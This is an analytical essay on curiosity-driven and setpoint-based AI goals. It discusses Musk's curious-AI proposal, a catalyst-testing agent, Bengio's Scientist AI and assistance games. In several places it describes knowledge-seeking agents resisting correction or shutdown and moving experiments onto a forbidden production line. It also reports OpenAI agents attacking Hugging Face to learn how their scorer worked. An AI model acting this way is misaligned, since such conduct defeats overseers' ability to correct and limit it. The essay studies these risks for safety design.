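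Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument to its extreme in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be lethal if it cared about truth above all else, because happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. This seems right for an agent with no other values and enough power to take whatever it wants. A weaker agent might need people to run its power stations, and would then have to trade with them.

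A knowledge-seeking agent would also have a reason to resist correction. In a second set-up, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite each agent's program. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to prevent this, because a changed program might stop learning. It would have the same reason to resist a change its designers wanted to make.

A homeostatic agent has a limited appetite, because it is punished for eating beyond its setpoint. But it may go to great lengths to protect its supply so that it can stay at the setpoint. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate to reach a safe state in which to use its delusion box.

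Neither kind of agent cares about people unless its designer gives it a reason to. To the KL agent, people matter only as sources of information, or as help or hindrance in getting it. A thermostat will keep heating a room even when the person in it has a fever. But a designer can choose a setpoint that concerns someone's welfare, such as a patient's blood sugar, which gives the agent a reason to look after that one thing, whereas a goal of pure information gain leaves the designer no such choice.

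A machine can also do harm to get information that serves some other purpose. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It found that their main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for their assigned tasks. The agents sought that information in the course of a task, so the attack is not evidence that knowing was a final goal for them.

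### Would a curious machine protect people?

Elon Musk argued in 2023, the year he founded xAI, that curiosity would make an AI safe. In remarks that Alexander quotes, Musk proposed building a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He thought it would favour humanity's survival because a world with people is much more interesting than one without, as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming in a morality, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that a machine with programmed values might flip to the opposite ones.

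The argument applies only to an AI that values knowledge for its own sake. The forum post *Maximal curiousity is not useful* uses the example of a child who loves dinosaurs to distinguish this from valuing truth because it is useful for other goals. An AI that wanted truth only for that reason would treat people however its other goals required.

Alexander shares Musk's unease about giving AI one group's values, and he thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as its safety didn't rest on that goal alone. But he objects that finding people interesting is different from wanting them to flourish. An AI might find their suffering more interesting, or keep them in tanks and prod them to see what happens. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats, learned what they wanted to know and gone back to less pleasant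 experiments. An AI also might not need to keep a society intact to study it, if it could scan people and simulate them with little compute.

Alexander also thinks curiosity does nothing to prevent the flip Musk fears. If values tend to turn into their opposites, a curious AI could come to prefer boring moon dust to cities. He sees little evidence that such flips happen often.

The best defence of Musk's view is probably that people keep doing new things, so an agent that destroyed them would lose a source of information it might not be able to replace. Suppose again that lever B's digit has a 10% chance of flipping between pulls, and the agent wants to know what the digit is at each moment. Taking B apart reveals the digit once, which is worth 1 bit. Leaving it intact is worth 1 bit for the first pull and 0.469 bits for each later one, a discounted total of 5.22 bits with γ = 0.9, so the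 agent has a good reason not to break the lever.

An agent that suspects it hasn't yet thought of the right questions has another reason to preserve what it studies. It may even want to avoid interfering, just as biologists often watch wild animals from a distance because captivity changes their behavior. This partly answers Alexander's worry about the tanks.

However, the agent preserves lever B only because it is curious about the current digit. An agent that wants to know the rule behind the digits, such as the KL agent, loses interest once it has learned that they flip at random 10% of the time. Musk's phrase about understanding the universe suggests an interest in rules, and an AI might one day learn most of the rules of human behaviour. Even the agent that cares about the current digit will scrap the lever if it can get 6 bits from the parts. Preserving humanity as a source of information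 also doesn't protect any particular person, or stop an AI from causing a famine to see how people respond.

A setpoint wouldn't necessarily be safer. An agent whose target was 8 billion living people would have a reason to keep people alive, but it could meet that target by keeping them in tanks.

Alexander's strongest argument is that Musk would have no way to stop an AI whose only goal was curiosity, whatever it found interesting. If Musk instead built an AI that followed his orders, he could tell it to be as curious as possible, and to stop if it began to hurt people. An AI that obeys one person is dangerous in a different way, as Alexander recognises when he praises Musk for not wanting to become a dictator. But Alexander notes that Musk would still be choosing the curious AI's goal, and couldn't change it if it went badly.

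Musk has since added to his list of values and proposed other safeguards. Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025) reports that he named truth, beauty and curiosity. In July 2026, he proposed that the leading companies discuss safety every few weeks and review one another's most advanced models before release, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026). Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* reports that he told employees of the coding company Cursor in a speech that people will not be able to control AI. He concluded that his company must build technology that controls it automatically before its rivals do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of Musk's reason for needing to build powerful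 AI before others.

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended prospectus for investors, describes the language model Grok as truth-seeking, which it defines as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence and logic. This definition doesn't include Musk's claim that such an AI would protect people. A model could satisfy much of the definition by answering questions accurately, without ever setting out to learn something.

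The prospectus also describes Musk's mission as enabling *humanity* to understand the universe. That goal is somewhat safer than having an AI understand it, because the AI would need to keep some people alive and able to learn. However, the goal doesn't specify how many people or how free they should be.

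## How should a goal of inquiry be specified?

Many of these dangers depend on how the designer writes the agent's goal. Suppose a chemist asks an agent which of four catalysts works best for a reaction. She knows from earlier work that at most one is much better than the rest. In each trial the agent runs the reaction with one catalyst, which passes if the yield is above 80%. An outstanding catalyst passes 90% of its trials and an ordinary one passes 10%. The agent starts with five equally likely hypotheses, one for each catalyst and one for "none stands out". Each pass multiplies the odds that the tested catalyst is outstanding by nine, and each failure divides them by nine.

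The designer gives the agent this specification:

- *Objective*: say which catalyst stands out, or that none does. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 19, and "undecided" earns 0.
- *Test*: a second laboratory runs the named catalyst ten times with fresh material and accepts the answer if at least six runs pass. If the agent says that none stands out, the laboratory tests all four.
- *Budget*: 30 trials.
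- *Forbidden experiments*: no trial above 250°C, and none on the factory's production line.
- *Stopping rule*: report an answer as soon as its probability reaches 99%, and then do nothing more.

With these points, answering is better than "undecided" only if the agent is more than 95% sure. If the first catalyst passes three trials in a row, the probability that it stands out reaches 729/733, or 99.5%, and the agent reports it. To report that none stands out, the agent needs at least twelve failures, three for each catalyst.

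### The question and the reward

Suppose the designer removes the objective and rewards the agent for information of any kind. The laboratory also has an unlabelled powder with eight equally likely compositions, and one test would identify it. That test is worth 3 bits, while the first catalyst trial is worth only 0.36, so the agent starts with the powder. It then has a reason to investigate everything else in the building.

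A particular question keeps the agent working on the catalysts but makes it indifferent to everything else. If one catalyst produced a by-product worth more than the product, the agent would have no reason to investigate it. The designer could require the agent to record any result that its hypotheses predicted badly and let the chemist decide whether to follow it up.

The designer also has to choose what to reward. An agent rewarded for surprise would keep testing a spoiled sample that gave random results, just as it would keep pulling lever A. Rewarding information gain prevents this, but that reward depends on the agent's own beliefs. If the yield gauge reads ten points too high, an ordinary catalyst with a true yield of 75% will pass every time. The agent will then become 99% sure of a wrong answer and receive nearly the same reward as for a right one.

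The second laboratory would catch this mistake if it used its own gauge. Its test would reject an outstanding catalyst about once in 600 cases and accept an ordinary one about once in 6,800. An agent that expects this test has a reason to check its gauge before starting, if its hypotheses include the possibility that the gauge is faulty.

Independent tests have drawbacks too. They are unavailable for many questions, and they give no reward until the end, which slows learning. The designer can ease the second problem by having the agent choose each trial for its expected information gain, while rewarding it only for the test result. An agent may also try to influence the test. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, seem to have been interested mainly in how their scorer worked. The test also has to resemble the intended use, since ten runs won't reveal that a catalyst wears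 out after a hundred.

### Stopping, spending and forbidden experiments

Without the stopping rule, the agent keeps testing after it has a good answer. At 99.5% certainty, its expected score is 0.89, and the remaining 27 trials can raise it close to 1. Since trials carry no penalty, the agent has no reason to leave any unused.

A deduction of points for each trial could replace the rule. If the agent lost 0.01 points per trial, it would stop when one catalyst had about four more passes than failures, because trying for a fifth would lose more points than it was expected to gain. With a deduction, the number of trials depends on the value of the answer, which is useful when the designer has set that value sensibly. However, if the designer raised the points for right and wrong answers a thousandfold and kept the same deduction, the agent would do more trials, whereas a 99% threshold would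 not change.

Even with a stopping rule, the budget matters when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose one catalyst alternates between passing and failing, as lever C alternated between 1 and 0, and the other three always fail. The agent's probability for that catalyst never rises above about 90%, so the agent stops only when its budget runs out after 30 trials, and it answers "undecided".

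If the designer removes the list of forbidden experiments, the agent may move to the production line. Suppose the line's instruments are so accurate that only one trial in a thousand gives the wrong result. The first trial there is then worth 0.71 bits, about twice as much as a laboratory trial. Testing an ordinary catalyst on the line would ruin a day's output, but the agent's score doesn't include the factory's losses.

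The designer could penalize such experiments instead of forbidding them, but an important enough question would then justify any of them. A ban holds however much the agent would learn, but the designer has to foresee what to ban, and this list leaves out high pressure, for example. A list of *permitted* experiments is safer because anything the designer overlooked stays forbidden, though that may include the one experiment that would answer the question.

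### Borrowing from setpoints

The stopping rule gives the agent a point at which it has nothing left to do, like a thermostat in a room that is warm enough. Some researchers want AI systems more generally to have bounded goals of this kind. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that safety tests have neglected basic ideas from biology and economics, including homeostasis.

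Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) argue in *BioBlue* that the penalty for overshooting a setpoint makes an agent safer, because the agent then has no reason to increase a quantity without limit. For goals with no natural upper limit, such as money, they recommend diminishing returns, so that each further unit is worth less than the last. An agent with several goals of these kinds should do reasonably well on all of them instead of sacrificing the others for one.

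Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, behave this way in four text simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model received the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and output one or two whole numbers.

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows faster when more is left | Claude took too much; GPT-4o mini took too little and often fell into repetitive cycles |
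| Keep one quantity near its setpoint | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their setpoints | Both models sometimes drove one quantity far above its setpoint |
| Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns | Both models tended to put everything into one goal |

The failures often came after a good start. In one run of the third task, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their setpoints for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second quantity, which ended 227 units too high. In another run it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 units in a step, and ended nearly 11,000 units above the setpoint. The 325 units earned it 325 points for consumption, but it was losing more than 100,000 points a step because each unit of excess carried a 10-point penalty.

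In one run of the fourth task, Claude put all its units into the first goal from step 11 to the end. By then, ten more units for the first goal earned less than 1 point, while ten units for the second would have earned more than 6. The penalty for neglecting the second goal had reached 460 points per step. Explicitly telling the models to balance the goals improved their performance, but they still sometimes failed.

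Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying patterns in their own earlier replies, or defaulting to maximising. They identified the failures by reading the logs and don't report how often each occurred. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The simulations also rewarded every unit consumed, even above the setpoint, which may have confused the models despite the much larger penalties.

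The setpoints in these tests were instructions in a prompt, and the models had not been trained to be homeostatic agents. Their failures are therefore not evidence against building a setpoint into an agent's reward, but they are a good reason not to rely on a written instruction to stop. In the catalyst example, a few lines of ordinary code could count the trials and lock the reactor after the thirtieth, even if the agent tried to continue.

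An agent with a built-in setpoint of exactly 100 paperclips in a bin could still count them endlessly and build a fortress around the bin to stop anyone from taking one. The catalyst agent is therefore safer if its stopping rule ends all its activity at 99% certainty than if it has to maintain that certainty.

### Can there be enough knowledge?

For a particular question, "enough knowledge" can be defined as a probability of being right, such as 99%. The right figure depends on what people will do with the answer. A 1% chance of error may be acceptable for a small reactor but not for a drug that millions of people will take. For knowledge in general, there is no obvious figure, and an agent studying lever D could always learn more.

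A setpoint for certainty also gives the agent a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the agent has seen three passes and could run a fourth trial. A failure would lower its probability for that catalyst from 99.5% to 95.3% and raise its entropy from 0.06 to 0.37 bits. A homeostatic agent that could tell a failure was likely would therefore do better not to look at the result. An agent rewarded by the second laboratory would want to see it, because it might prevent a wrong answer.

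Engineers partly solve a related problem by allowing small deviations from a target. Many thermostats let the temperature drift slightly before they switch on again, and the agents in *BioBlue* received no penalty within 10 units of a setpoint. An inquiry could similarly close when the probability of an answer reaches 99% and reopen if later evidence brings it below 95%. If the agent has stopped, something outside it has to reopen the inquiry, such as a report of disappointing yields from the factory.

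An agent with any such target also misses whatever it would have found by continuing. Scientists sometimes make discoveries by retesting a result that everyone considered settled. The chemist may accept missing such discoveries in return for an agent that stops, but a research institute might not.

### Predicting without acting

The strictest limit on experiments is to forbid them all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories to explain a body of data, and its inference machine estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is right. The system is supposed to have no lasting goals and no memory between questions.

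Training changes only the system's parameters, to fit a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Such an AI might try to make the world more predictable, like the agent that smashed the levers. They also propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist, so that it can't choose a self-fulfilling prediction.

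A Scientist AI could estimate how likely each catalyst is to pass a trial under each hypothesis. A separate program could then calculate how much the chemist would learn from each trial, and she could choose which one to run. Bengio and colleagues argue that turning predictions into experimental designs in this way removes the need for reinforcement-learning agents in scientific discovery.

However, choosing experiments is a way of acting. If the chemist always runs the trial at the top of the list, then the predictor, the program and the chemist together behave like the KL agent, with a person doing the manual work. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system which only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who use it, and that some of the dangers of agents could return if people ask it for plans.

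The separation still helps because the rule for choosing experiments is a short piece of code that people can read and change, whereas a trained agent's preferences are hidden in its network. But a program that picks the most informative trial will rank experiments on the production line first unless somebody has excluded them, so the designer needs the same list of forbidden experiments as before.

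Scientist AI also has to search for theories, even if it never operates a reactor. Bengio and colleagues compare this to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, which gives the height only where you stand. You would have to check every spot to be sure you hadn't missed a higher peak. They suggest starting the system with all existing human theories, but this doesn't guarantee that it will find better ones.

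Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop the idea. It launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that Canada and Germany have since added C$300 million, which will help pay for more researchers and computing power. LawZero also plans to open an office in Berlin.

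Its main theoretical result so far is the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). The argument requires the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The system should then learn to explain what people write without adopting their goals. Training must also never reward a prediction for what happens after people act on it. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much.

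The paper's central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. For illustration, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made them a thousand times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't establish that R or C is small, but Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors.

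The theorem also covers only the predictor. The 2026 paper doesn't address misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate, auditable code would handle actions such as searching or using tools. That code would also choose experiments, so the theorem doesn't answer the objection that choosing them is acting. The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues describe what the data-labeling step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

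### Systems that set their own problems

A Scientist AI waits for questions, and the catalyst agent stops once it has answered one. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a superhuman AI will have to keep producing new things. They call a system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The output is novel if it becomes increasingly hard to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and learnable if seeing more of it helps an observer predict it better. White noise isn't learnable, and the catalyst agent produces nothing novel after it reports its answer.

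Such a system is attractive because people's questions limit what a question-answering machine can find. The chemist asked about four catalysts, but it might have been better to ask whether the reaction needed a catalyst at all.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a language model to invent programming problems and then solve them. A program ran the code to check the answers. The model received no reward for inventing a problem that it always or never solved. Otherwise the reward was 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solved in two out of eight attempts earned 0.75. This favored problems that were hard for the model but that it could sometimes solve. The check didn't rely on the model's own judgment, but it didn't measure whether a problem was worth solving.

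An open-ended system by definition has no final stopping rule, but a designer could still give each question its own budget and stopping rule, and require a person to approve the next one. Ady and colleagues' agent worked similarly, since each search ended before it went back to the bookshop for another. Approval would slow the system down, and people might reject good questions they didn't understand. Approval still seems worth the delay, because a list of forbidden experiments written for catalysts would be little use if the system moved on to viruses.

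### Finding out what people want

In all these designs, somebody still has to specify the agent's goal, and may get it wrong. The chemist asked for the best catalyst, and the designer took that to mean the one with the highest yield, but the chemist may care more about price. An agent could try to find out which she cares about more if its final goal were to give her what she wanted.

Researchers model this situation as an *assistance game*, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is at the start. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). Because the assistant scores well only when the human does, it has a reason to watch her, ask questions and take her corrections seriously.

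Suppose two catalysts remain, and their value to the chemist depends on what she wants:

| | She wants a high yield | She wants a low price |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Catalyst 2 | 4 | 10 |

If the assistant thinks the two aims are equally likely, catalyst 1 is worth 6 on average and catalyst 2 is worth 7. Asking her takes time, which subtracts 1 point, but lets the assistant choose correctly, for a total of 9, so it asks. If it is already 90% sure that she wants a low price, catalyst 2 is worth 9.4, which is more than the 9 it would get by asking, so it doesn't ask. The assistant stops being curious about her when further answers would no longer help her, so it needs no separate stopping rule.

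The main argument for treating knowledge as a means is that an agent that values knowledge only for its uses has no reason to run pointless experiments. If the chemist tries to stop a trial, an assistant that is unsure of her aims can take this as evidence that the trial is harming something she cares about. An agent that was certain of its objective would treat it only as an interruption. The catalyst agent, whose objective was to find the answer, would have a reason to prevent her from stopping it, though it couldn't do much harm with 30 trials and a locked reactor.

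This approach is limited by the aims the assistant can consider. If the chemist's real concern is toxic waste, but the assistant has only ever considered yield and price, her answers may make it increasingly confident of the wrong aim. Learning about people can also be intrusive. Reading the chemist's private messages might let the assistant avoid the 1-point penalty for asking a question, so an assistant that didn't realise she valued her privacy would need a list of forbidden experiments too.

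Earlier experiments with assistance games used small grids and about ten or fewer possible goals for the human. *AssistanceZero* scaled the method up to a building game based on Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But all of these goals are structures to build, so the assistant could never infer that the person would rather do something other than build.
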